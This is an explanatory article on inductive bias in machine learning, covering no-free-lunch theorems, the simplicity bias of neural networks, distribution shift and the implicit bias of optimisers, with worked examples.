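# Inductive bias in machine learning and failure on data unlike the training set

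## What inductive bias is and why every learner has one

A learner's inductive bias is everything, apart from the training examples, that makes it choose one rule over others that fit those examples equally well. Every learner needs one, because many rules fit any finite set of examples but disagree about cases outside it. Most learners in use favour rules that are simple by some measure, which tends to work when new data resemble the training data and can fail when they don't.

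### Learning from labelled examples

Supervised learning starts from examples, each consisting of an input and a label, the right answer for that input. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of mangoes at a market. A shopper scores each mango for colour, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and for softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy), then eats it and notes whether it was good. The two scores are the input and the verdict is the label. The learner is a procedure, in practice a computer program, that takes these examples and returns a rule, which is a function that assigns a label to every possible input, including mangoes nobody has tasted. The rule is also called a model, a classifier or a hypothesis. Image recognition has the same form on a larger scale. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, holds 60,000 small pictures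 in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The colour values of a picture's pixels are the input and its class is the label.

Training error is the share of training examples a rule gets wrong. A table that merely stores the examples has zero training error, so a perfect fit proves little by itself. The shopper wants a rule that works on the next mango. Nobody can compute the error rate on new mangoes directly, so practitioners estimate it by test error, the share of mistakes on labelled examples that they kept out of training.

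Many rules usually have the same training error, and the learner has to return one of them. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and Desjardins, 1995) quotes this definition and then broadens it. Statisticians use the same word for the difference between the average of an estimate over many possible samples and the true value, and people who complain that an algorithm treats some social group unfairly use it for that unfairness.

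A restriction bias limits which rules a learner can express at all. If the shopper's learner can only draw one straight line across the square of colour and softness, it will never return the rule that mangoes of middling softness are good and all others bad, however many examples support it. A preference bias leaves every rule available and ranks them. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains the idea with a polynomial, a curve of the form w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_J x^J, where J is large enough for the curve to pass through every data point. The learner then looks for the coefficients that minimise

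misfit to the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ greater than 1.

Because γʲ grows with j, the penalty is far larger for a coefficient on x¹⁵ than for the same coefficient on x. When the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, and the penalty selects the one whose higher-order coefficients are all zero. When the data follow a more complex curve, the model uses higher-order terms as far as the fit requires.

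Wilson compared this penalised 15th-order polynomial with an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial and a second-order one, on three problems of differing complexity and with training sets of various sizes. The penalised version did at least as well as the others in every case. He concludes that restriction biases are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, since they rule out in advance possibilities that may turn out to be true. Three toy problems alone would be weak evidence for such a general claim, but he also cites work on neural networks that are biased towards rotational symmetry without being restricted to it. On molecules, whose properties do not depend on orientation, these networks did about as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and they did much better on data where the symmetry was only approximate.

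### Where the bias comes from

Inductive bias enters a learning system at several points, and engineers do not always choose it deliberately.

- The model class is the set of rules that the learner can express. From the same data, a decision tree gives predictions that jump in steps, while a linear regression gives predictions that change steadily with the input.
- The architecture of a neural network is the arrangement of its units and connections. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so a pattern that it learns in one corner counts in all the others.
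- The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that training sets. The usual choice is gradient descent, which moves the weights repeatedly in the direction that reduces the error. In linear regression with more weights than examples, Sterkenburg and colleagues note, it provably ends at the perfect fit with the smallest weights, although nothing in its instructions mentions size.
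- A penalty term adds a cost for some rules to the quantity that the learner minimises, as Wilson's does for high powers of x.
- Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples. Mirrored copies of photographs, under their old labels, contain no new observations. They express the engineer's belief that left and right do not matter.
- Pretraining is training on a large general dataset, before further training of the same model on a smaller specific one (fine-tuning). For the second stage, whatever the first left in the weights acts as a bias. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that the language model GPT-2 favours simple repeating sequences even with random weights, and favours them more after pretraining on text.

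Researchers disagree about how much each of these contributes. Many credit the optimiser with most of the success of neural networks. Wilson doubts this, and points to experiments in which other researchers drew weights at random until a setting fit the training data. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained in the normal way. He argues that, in a large network, the settings that fit the data and also work on new inputs take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that fit and then fail, so almost any search will find a good one. Random guessing is much too slow for practical use, but the result suggests that a good part of the bias comes from the architecture.

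### Three yes-or-no inputs

A small example shows why some bias is necessary. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) consider predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will taste good from three features: whether it is hot, is brightly coloured, and reeks. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, there are eight possible combinations, from 000 to 111. A rule labels each combination good (1) or bad (0), so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

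Suppose the eater has tasted five of the eight bowls. The cold bowls 000, 001 and 010 were bad, and the hot, dull bowls 100 and 101 were good. Each tasting rules out half of the remaining rules, so eight rules are left. They agree on the five tasted bowls and differ on the other three.

| A bowl is good when it is… | 011: cold, bright, reeking | 110: hot, bright, no smell | 111: hot, bright, reeking |
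|---|---|---|---|
| hot and dull | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hot, unless it is bright without a smell | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| hot, unless it is bright and reeking | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| hot | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| hot and dull, or cold, bright and reeking | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| hot if dull, reeking if bright | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| either hot, or bright and reeking, but not all three | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| hot, or bright and reeking, or all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

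Every column has four 1s and four 0s, no matter how the five bowls tasted. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already labelled, k^(n−m) rules fit the labelled inputs, and exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each label to any unseen input. Here the two numbers are 8 and 4. A learner that treats all 256 rules as equally likely therefore gives an untasted bowl a one-half chance of being good, both before and after the five tastings. Two more tastings would not help, because the two remaining rules would give the last bowl different labels.

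The five bowls support "hot" no more than "hot and dull". Most people would still settle on "hot" at once, because they prefer one condition to two, and perhaps because of earlier experience with porridge.

The same table leads to the best-known theorem in this area. Any learner makes three predictions for the untasted bowls. One of the eight rules makes all three correct, three rules make two correct, three make one correct, and one makes none correct, so the average error is one half. Since this holds for every possible set of verdicts on the five tasted bowls, it also holds on average over all 256 rules. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general version, known as the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning. For any two learners there are, loosely speaking, as many target rules for which the first makes fewer errors outside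 the training set as there are for which the second does. The theorem applies even to cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several learners on examples left out of their training and keeping the most accurate. By Wolpert's count, keeping the least accurate would lead to fewer errors outside the training set just as often.

Learning from earlier tasks can strengthen a bias that a learner already has, but it cannot create one from nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by applying the same counting argument to whole tasks instead of single inputs. They imagine a vast population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps every number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures whose function returns it unchanged survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three numbers correctly. But if the first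 generation contained all possible functions in equal proportion, only one in 19 survivors gets through a fourth day with a new number, the same rate as blind guessing.

### Real data are far from random

All of this depends on giving every rule equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert gives no good reason for this assumption, and that it amounts to assuming learning is impossible, because past cases then carry no information about future ones. Goldblum and colleagues challenge the same assumption with data. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. Random strings rarely have a short program. At most about one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string.

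They tested whether real labels are like that by training a classifier on a dataset and using its predictions to encode the labels. A label to which the classifier gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so confident, correct predictions produce a short code. They then added the size of the compressed classifier and compared the total with the number of bits needed to write the labels out directly. The total was far smaller for most of the tabular datasets they tried and for standard image datasets, which would almost never happen with labels drawn at random.

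If real tasks tend to follow simple rules, and neural networks tend to prefer such rules, then one learner can work for many tasks. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by training a convolutional network, a type designed for photographs, on tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. They turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in such a picture have no particular connection, so the architecture's assumptions are wrong for it, but the network still predicted well. Its performance closely matched a calculation based only on its training error and how far the trained network could be compressed, which suggests that its success came mostly from a general preference for simple rules.

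In another experiment they combined a small image network, which does better on small datasets, with a large network, which does better on large datasets, and added a penalty for relying on the large network. The combination did well on both kinds of dataset. Wilson finds the same lesson in the history of the field. Researchers first used features that experts designed by hand, then separate kinds of network for images and text, and now use a single architecture, the transformer, for nearly everything. That convergence would be hard to explain if every problem needed its own bias.

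Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, rejects this kind of reply. He argues that knowing the world does not weight all rules equally doesn't tell anyone which learner to use, and that a preference for short programs is one more assumption about the world. His first point has less force against Goldblum and colleagues than against most critics, because they measured how actual datasets depart from equal weighting, but his second point still holds. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of a single rule with its accuracy on new data, and that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so the rule "hot" is short only in a language that has a word for it.

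There is also evidence that the preference suits some domains better than others. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that the simplicity bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, including those that use tables of data. This need not contradict the experiment with clicks and delays, because a network can predict a table well and still be less accurate than a learner with a more suitable bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a weaker form of the theorem that holds however the dispute is resolved, because it doesn't assign weights to rules. In this form, for any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well.

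### The same-distribution assumption

A learner can fail because its bias does not suit the task. It can also learn a task well and then meet inputs of a kind that its training never included, and Goldblum and colleagues are careful to keep this second problem apart from no free lunch. The standard theory of learning sets it aside by assumption. It supposes that the training examples and all later cases come independently from one probability distribution over inputs and labels, the training distribution. On that supposition it can prove guarantees, of which one of the simplest reads

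R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

R(h) is the probability that rule h gets a new case wrong, R̂(h) is its error rate on n examples, and P(h) is the weight it had before anyone saw those examples. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. P(h) represents the inductive bias, since a rule with more weight in advance gets a tighter guarantee. Goldblum and colleagues work out the bound for an engineer who picks the best of 100 million models by their scores on 20,000 held-out examples. With more than 99 per cent probability, the chosen model's true error rate is within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on those examples.

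That result holds only for cases from the training distribution. The inequality gives no figure for out-of-distribution data, meaning data from any other distribution. Suppose the kitchen serves only the five kinds of oatmeal already tasted. A test on a thousand more bowls would then contain the same five kinds, and all eight rules in the table would pass it without a mistake. If a new cook starts serving bright, hot bowls, the rules "hot" and "hot and dull" give opposite answers, and the thousand earlier bowls don't show which is right.

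Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, put this in mathematical terms. If the training distribution never produces an input, it does not determine how that input relates to a label, so no number of training examples can reveal the relation. They propose measuring a shift by comparing the labels of new inputs with those of nearby training inputs. This works but requires labelled examples from the new distribution, which a user seldom has at first.

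### Kinds of change, and rules that pass the same test

Under covariate shift, the frequency or range of the inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a neural network that controls a traffic light based on the number of vehicles in each lane. When traffic grows, the network receives counts that were not in its training data. The old examples are still correct, and adding examples from the busier road would fix the problem if they can be collected.

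Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that it can arise where the classes depend on a frame of reference. For example, a rule trained twenty years ago to identify expensive monthly rents will now misjudge many flats, even at rents that were common in its training data. Training it on more examples from that time would only reinforce the mistake. Real changes often combine several kinds of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that assuming only the inputs shift, or only the proportions of the labels, is not enough for common tasks, though theorists favor both assumptions because they are easy to work with.

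A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Suppose the shopper bought every mango at two stalls, and the better stall puts a red sticker on its fruit. A rule based on the sticker is correct on every mango in the sample. It stops working when the other stall starts using the same stickers, even though the mangoes taste the same as before.

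Underspecification occurs when rules that behave differently in use score equally well on the training and test data. If all the stickered mangoes were soft and all the others hard, a rule based on softness and a rule based on the sticker would score the same in training and on any test with fruit from those two stalls. The learner's inductive bias determines which rule the shopper ends up with. A sticker is simpler to detect in a photograph, but softness may be simpler for a learner whose inputs come from a pressure gauge.

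## A small network learning seven-bit rules

A neural network with more weights than training examples can usually fit them perfectly, even when the labels are meaningless. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in the CIFAR-10 picture set with a class drawn at random, then trained standard networks with the settings they had used for the correct labels. The networks learned every random label but misclassified about 90 per cent of new pictures, the error rate expected from guessing among ten classes. When trained on the correct labels, the same networks fit their training set and classify most new pictures correctly.

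This was a problem for the classical theory of learning, which bases its guarantees on capacity, the flexibility with which a class of rules can fit arbitrary labels. The theory gives no useful guarantee for a class flexible enough to fit random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that gradient descent can't be limited to a small, inflexible part of what the network can express, because it fitted the random labels. The usual safeguards don't account for the success either, since accuracy on new pictures fell only slightly when Zhang and colleagues switched off data augmentation, the penalty on large weights and dropout (randomly disabling units during training). According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, guarantees based on architecture alone are usually too weak, and informative ones must also use something like the size of the weights,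 a prior over rules or the structure of the data.

A network trained on photographs can express many rules that fit its training set perfectly. Some also work on new pictures, but vastly more memorise the training set and fail elsewhere, and training somehow finds one that works. Nobody can list the candidate rules for photographs, so a group at Oxford studied a problem small enough that they could count the possible rules.

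### 128 cases and 3 × 10³⁸ rules

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained networks on yes-or-no rules with seven binary inputs, a larger version of the oatmeal table. Seven inputs give 2⁷ = 128 cases and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible rules. The network had ten layers of 40 units, with about 15,000 weights, enough to express any of these rules. The researchers picked a target rule, trained the network on 64 random cases until it made no errors on them, and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules (2⁶⁴) fit the training cases, but only the target is also correct on all the test cases.

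A network computes some rule even before training, when its weights are random. Mingard and colleagues define the prior P(f) as the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the rule f. They estimated it by drawing weights 100 million times and counting how often each rule came up. A small number of rules appeared again and again. If all rules were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and the same rule would practically never appear twice. For a standard network, the probability of the r-th most common rule is close to 1/(89r), so the most common one turns up about once in 89 draws.

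The common rules are simple ones, and saying so precisely requires a measure. Kolmogorov complexity is the natural choice, but no procedure can find the shortest program for every string. The researchers used Lempel-Ziv complexity as a stand-in. They wrote each rule as a string of 128 labels, ordered from input 0000000 to input 1111111. The algorithm reads along the string and cuts it into pieces, starting a new piece whenever it has read a pattern that has not occurred before. The score is

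K = log₂(128) × (pieces read forwards + pieces read backwards) / 2,

except that a string of only 0s or only 1s scores log₂(128) = 7. The rule "copy the last input" gives 010101…, which splits into 0, 1 and a remainder that merely repeats, so it scores 7 × 3 = 21. Strings without a pattern break into many pieces, and the highest score among 100 million random strings was 179. Since nobody needs much more than 128 bits to write down 128 labels, the measure exaggerates at the top of the scale. That matters little here, because most of the argument concerns the lower part.

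Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had already found in 2018 how the prior depends on this score. As Mingard and colleagues report it, the relation is

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on the rule. The highest probability that a rule can have falls exponentially as its complexity rises. The relation sets only an upper limit, and some simple rules lie far below it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of the paper. With five inputs instead of seven, the rule "the last two inputs are equal" has the string 1001 repeated eight times. It is short by the Lempel-Ziv measure and easy to put into words, but it did not appear once in 100 million draws.

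### Why a mild preference is not enough

A mild preference for simple rules has almost no effect on which rule a learner finds, because complex rules are so numerous. The number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, for the same reason that there are twice as many eleven-digit binary numbers as ten-digit ones. By an ideal measure of complexity, half of all rules have the maximum complexity and a quarter are one bit below it.

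The probability that random weights give some rule of complexity K, written P(K), is the number of such rules times the average probability of each. Suppose that the probability of a rule falls as 2^(−αK). Then

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

When α is 0, the learner has no preference, and the most complex rules get almost all the probability. When α is 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity gets the same total. Small departures from 1 change the outcome greatly. At α = 0.9, a single rule of complexity 20 is still 2⁹⁰ times as likely as a single rule of complexity 120, but all the rules of complexity 120 together are about a thousand times as likely as all those of complexity 20.

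A training set of 64 labels then eliminates all but a fraction 2⁻⁶⁴ of the 2¹²⁸ rules. For a learner without a preference, this doesn't help predict the other 64 labels, and the remaining rules are still overwhelmingly complex. When P(K) is flat, however, the complex rules start with no more total probability than the simple ones, and the examples eliminate nearly all of the complex rules' share. If the target is simple, the target and similar rules that fit the examples hold most of the remaining probability.

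The same reasoning explains the random-label result of Zhang and colleagues. Random labels almost always rule out every simple rule, so a network that fits them perfectly must use a complex one. The network can always represent such rules, but it is unlikely to learn one when the labels follow a simple pattern.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

Earlier studies had also found that networks favour simple rules, but researchers could not vary the strength of this preference much, so some other property of networks might still have explained the good results. Mingard and colleagues varied the preference by changing the activation function, the fixed curve that each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. Most modern networks use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, or a smooth variant of it. The older tanh function is an S-shaped curve that levels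 off at −1 and 1.

In a tanh network, the prior depends on the standard deviation of the random starting weights. With a standard deviation of 1, the prior is almost the same as a ReLU network's. With a much larger one, the network becomes chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until neighbouring inputs give largely unrelated outputs. In the limit of infinite depth and standard deviation, all rules are equally likely.

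The researchers compared networks with weight spreads of 1 and 8. At a spread of 8, the simplest rules are still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule, but complex rules are so much more numerous that random weights mostly produce them. At a spread of 1, P(K) is nearly flat. The researchers also used a third learner with no bias, which picks at random among all the rules that fit the training data.

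For each target, they trained networks from 1,000 different starting points. On simple targets, the network with spread 1 made far fewer errors on the 64 unseen cases than the network with spread 8, although both fit the training cases perfectly. The unbiased learner did no better than chance. As the targets grew more complex, the gap between the two networks narrowed, and on very complex targets both did badly. This is expected from the no-free-lunch theorems, since an advantage on simple targets must be offset by worse performance on others.

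The two networks also made different kinds of mistake. The spread-8 network typically returned a rule more complex than the target, with irregularities the target lacks. The spread-1 network most often returned a simpler rule, which agrees with all 64 training labels and so differs from the target only on inputs the network has not seen.

In a further experiment, the researchers set a ceiling on complexity and discarded every solution above it. When the ceiling was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training data. All three did best when the ceiling equalled the target's complexity. Raising it further made the unbiased learner steadily worse but hardly affected the spread-1 network, which seldom found solutions more complex than the target. In 10,000 samples with 100 training cases, the spread-1 network found no solution with a complexity above about 70,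 and the spread-8 network found none below it.

A larger spread may change more than the preference for simplicity, such as how easily gradient descent makes progress. The comparison alone can't rule this out, but the next test makes it less likely.

### Predicting what training will find

If the prior really decides the outcome, it should be possible to predict what trained networks do without training any. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, takes a simple form here. Rules that get any training label wrong drop to zero, and all the others keep their relative probabilities:

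P(f | training data) = P(f) / (sum of P over all rules that fit).

This describes drawing random weights until a set of them fits the training data. Gradient descent works differently and is not guaranteed to select rules in the same proportions.

Summing over so many rules is impossible, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity and used an approximation. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of all cases has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random examples. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate rules they could find and multiplied the average by P(K). They compared the result with the rules learned by 1,000 networks, each with its own starting weights and training set. The predicted distribution over complexity matched the main features of the actual one for simple and complex targets, small and large training sets,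 and both spreads. Using one rule or fifty instead of five made little difference.

The agreement is approximate, and it concerns how complex the learned rule is, not which rule it is. But a prediction that uses only random weights and the target matches both the spread-8 network's failures and the other network's successes, so optimisation difficulties are probably not the main cause of those failures. The researchers also cite an earlier study of larger networks, trained on images and film reviews, in which gradient descent and random sampling selected rules with similar probabilities. They accept that the optimiser can still matter. Training on small batches of examples, for instance, can improve accuracy by up to five per cent, which is useful in practice but small compared with the difference between learning a rule and guessing.

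The group also trained similar networks on real images, using 1,000 pictures from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. As in the small problem, errors on new pictures rose with the spread of the starting weights. When the researchers randomised a quarter or half of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank. They could not repeat the Bayesian prediction because these problems are too large for it, so the evidence for the same mechanism is less direct and rests on the similarity of the results.

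### The role of the activation function

Untrained networks already show the preference, so part of it must come from their design. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which components produce it. They gave random weights to networks with two numerical inputs and evaluated each network on a grid of points to draw its function as a greyscale picture. They then measured how quickly brightness varies across the picture, what degree of polynomial is needed to approximate it, and how well it compresses. The three measures largely agreed.

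ReLU networks almost always produced simple pictures, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer, also tend to make the output simpler. Multiplying internal values by one another, as the attention layers of transformers do, tends to make it more complex. The number of units per layer had no effect. Changing the activation function had broadly the same effect in an untrained GPT-2, whose output became more repetitive with ReLU and less repetitive with tanh or sine.

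These differences persist after training. Teney and colleagues gave networks whole numbers from 0 to 15 and trained them to predict a label that depends on the remainder when their sum is divided by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label switch more often as the sum rises. The ReLU network learned only the version with divisor 10. It could fit the training data perfectly on the other two versions, but it failed on new examples. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the researchers suitably scaled the inputs to those functions. Others failed even then, so matching the overall level of complexity is not enough.

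*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* takes this further by letting an algorithm design the activation function for each dataset. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the function, trains a fresh network with it, and keeps changes that improve accuracy on held-out examples. For image classification, the search started from ReLU and ended very close to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use, with hardly any gain. When the networks had to predict a digit's value as a number instead of a class, using the same images, the best activation functions were irregular and the improvement was clear. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the learned activation functions closed the gap by allowing abrupt changes in the output. Simple functions still worked better on some of these datasets. The experiments used small, plain networks, so they don't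 establish how much the largest current models would gain.

Teney and colleagues suggest that the good match between ReLU and images came from researchers choosing their components by trial and error, largely on image tasks. If so, networks suit their data partly because people discarded the ones that didn't.

### Does "simplicity" explain anything?

Sterkenburg and colleagues think that explanations of this kind gain credibility from Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler of two adequate explanations. They point out that classical theory proves something about the capacity of a whole class of rules, whereas Mingard and others appeal to a different property, the simplicity of a single rule. Someone who writes down a thousand irregular rules in advance, and finds that one of them fits 64 random examples, can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 16 per cent. The figure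 is the same for a thousand short rules. The family of curves sin(αx) has only one adjustable number, yet it can produce any pattern of yes-or-no labels on suitably chosen points, however many there are.

Their other complaint, that simplicity depends on the encoding, applies to the Lempel-Ziv scores. Listing the 128 inputs in a scrambled order turns "copy the last input" into an irregular string with a high score. Mingard and colleagues reply that a full description would then have to include the scrambled order, which takes many more bits. There is also a theorem that a string's Kolmogorov complexities on two universal computers differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. But this constant can be larger than 128 bits, so the theorem doesn't answer the complaint for strings this short.

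However, the objection does not affect the central measurement, because P(f), the frequency with which random weights produce a rule, does not depend on the order in which the inputs are listed. The Lempel-Ziv score only summarises which rules are frequent. It generally does this well, though not for "the last two inputs are equal", and other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula, give similar results.

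The guarantee from the previous section is, moreover, a theorem that connects P(f) for a single rule with its accuracy. For a rule that fits m random examples perfectly, it takes the sharper form

error rate ≤ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m, with probability at least 1 − δ.

With 64 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the right-hand side is 1.43 if all rules are equally likely, which is useless as a limit because an error rate cannot exceed 1. For the thousandth most common rule of the standard network, it is about 0.22. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that more refined bounds that use a prior have given informative guarantees for networks trained on MNIST.

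Sterkenburg and colleagues anticipate this reply. They point out that a bound of this kind is tight only if the rules that fit the data have a high prior probability, which is an assumption about the task. The theorem does not require the rules to be simple, so a network whose prior favoured irregular rules would get equally good guarantees whenever one of those rules fitted the data. In the seven-bit experiment the assumption holds because the researchers chose the targets. When they chose parity, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s is even, a network trained on 16 of the 32 five-bit cases did worse than guessing. With seven inputs and 100 training cases, it learned parity well.

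The objection does not explain why so many real tasks have rules to which networks give high probability. The compression tests by Goldblum and colleagues are evidence that they do, but do not show why. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible reasons without endorsing any. One is that people collect and label data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, and another is that particular domains, such as photographs, have their own statistical structure. A separate explanation for each domain would fit the results on images and tables better than a general principle that the world is simple.

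### Training and test cases from one pool

The seven-bit network trains on a random half of the 128 cases and is tested on the rest. Much of its success depends on the split being random, because a rule's errors are then likely to show up in training, wherever they occur. A rule that is wrong on eight cases can fit the training set only if all eight fall in the test half, which has a chance of about 3 in 1,000.

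Suppose instead that the 64 training cases are exactly those whose first input is 0. Every rule that errs only when the first input is 1 now fits the training data, even if it is wrong in all 64 remaining cases. The factor (1 − ε)^m, which linked a good fit to a low error rate, no longer applies. The prior still ranks the candidates, and it would probably favour a rule that ignores the first input, because the second half of that rule's string repeats the first. If the target depends on the first input, that rule will fail on the new cases.

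## Two worked examples of prediction beyond the data

When every training case has 0 as its first input, the seven-bit network's prior indicates only what the network will probably do with a 1. Linear regression is simple enough to work out exactly. If it has more weights than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and a few lines of algebra show which one gradient descent will find.

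### Camels, cows and backgrounds

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the output w·x. Training minimises half the sum of the squared errors over the examples. One step of gradient descent with step size η is then

w ← w + η Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ.

Each step adds a multiple of every training input to the weights, and nothing else. Weights that start at zero therefore always remain a combination of training inputs, w = Xᵀa, where X is the table with one training input per row and a is a list of coefficients. A perfect fit requires Xw = y, so XXᵀa = y. If no training input is a combination of the others, this equation has exactly one solution, and gradient descent with small enough steps ends at

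w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Any other perfect fit differs from this one by some nonzero v with Xv = 0. Such a v is at right angles to every training input and hence to w. By Pythagoras, ‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², so gradient descent has therefore found the perfect fit with the smallest weights.

Suppose a linear model is trained to tell camels (label 1) from cows (label −1) in photographs using two features. The object cue, based on the animal's shape, is 1 for a camel and −1 for a cow. The background cue is 3 for desert and −3 for pasture. In training, every camel stands in a desert and every cow on a pasture, so every photograph gives the same equation for the weights, w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. Two of its solutions are (1, 0), which uses only the animal, and (0, 1/3), which uses only the background.

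With one camel photograph and η = 0.05, gradient descent moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0.05, 0.15) and then to (0.075, 0.225). Each step halves the error, and the weights approach (0.1, 0.3). A camel on a pasture has the features (1, −3), so the model outputs 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and classifies it as a cow.

If the background cue has size 0.5 instead of 3, the same formula gives the weights (0.8, 0.4). The output for a camel on a pasture is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is correct. For a background cue of size b, the output is (1 − b²)/(1 + b²), so the model misclassifies the camel when b exceeds 1. The large and small cues carry the same information in different units, so the model's answer depends on how the cue is encoded, which is the kind of dependence that Sterkenburg and colleagues criticise.

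If we add a third feature that records snow, and no training photograph contains any, every training input has a zero in that position. Training therefore leaves the weight for snow at its starting value of zero. Snow then has no effect on the model's output, although nothing in the data shows that snow is irrelevant. If the weight had started at a random value, it would have kept that value, and snow would shift the output in an arbitrary direction.

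### From smallest weights to widest margin

Classifiers usually train on a different measure of error, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y w·x)). It keeps falling as the output grows in the right direction and never reaches zero, so the weights grow for as long as training continues. There is no final set of weights to calculate, but the ratios between the weights do settle down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if some linear rule classifies all the training examples correctly, the weights approach the direction of

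the smallest w with yᵢ (w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example.

This is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. An example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its output, so late in training only the nearest examples still affect the boundary. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the maximum margin as the classification counterpart of the smallest weights in regression. For the camels and cows, both give the direction (1, 3), so the classifier also labels the camel on a pasture a "cow".

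The loss has no term for the margin or the size of the weights, so this preference comes from the optimiser alone. Researchers call such a preference an implicit bias. This particular bias takes effect very slowly. Over t steps, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, but the distance to the final direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why classifiers can keep improving long after they stop making errors on the training set.

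Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, has a different bias. It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move almost as fast as weights with large ones. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in linear classification, Adam approaches the separator whose largest single weight is as small as possible. For the large background cue, that separator is (0.25, 0.25). It relies less on the background, but its output for a camel on a pasture is −0.5, which is still wrong.

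The difference can matter more in neural networks. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a two-layer network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos, with a small red patch in the corner of every zero and a green one on the other digits. They then swapped the colours in the test images. The network trained with Adam classified 86 per cent of these images correctly, and the one trained with stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches) 66.6 per cent. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent also agreed with a purely linear model more often, in 95.5 per cent of cases compared with 84 per cent for Adam. They caution that the simpler solution can be the better one when the data do not change.

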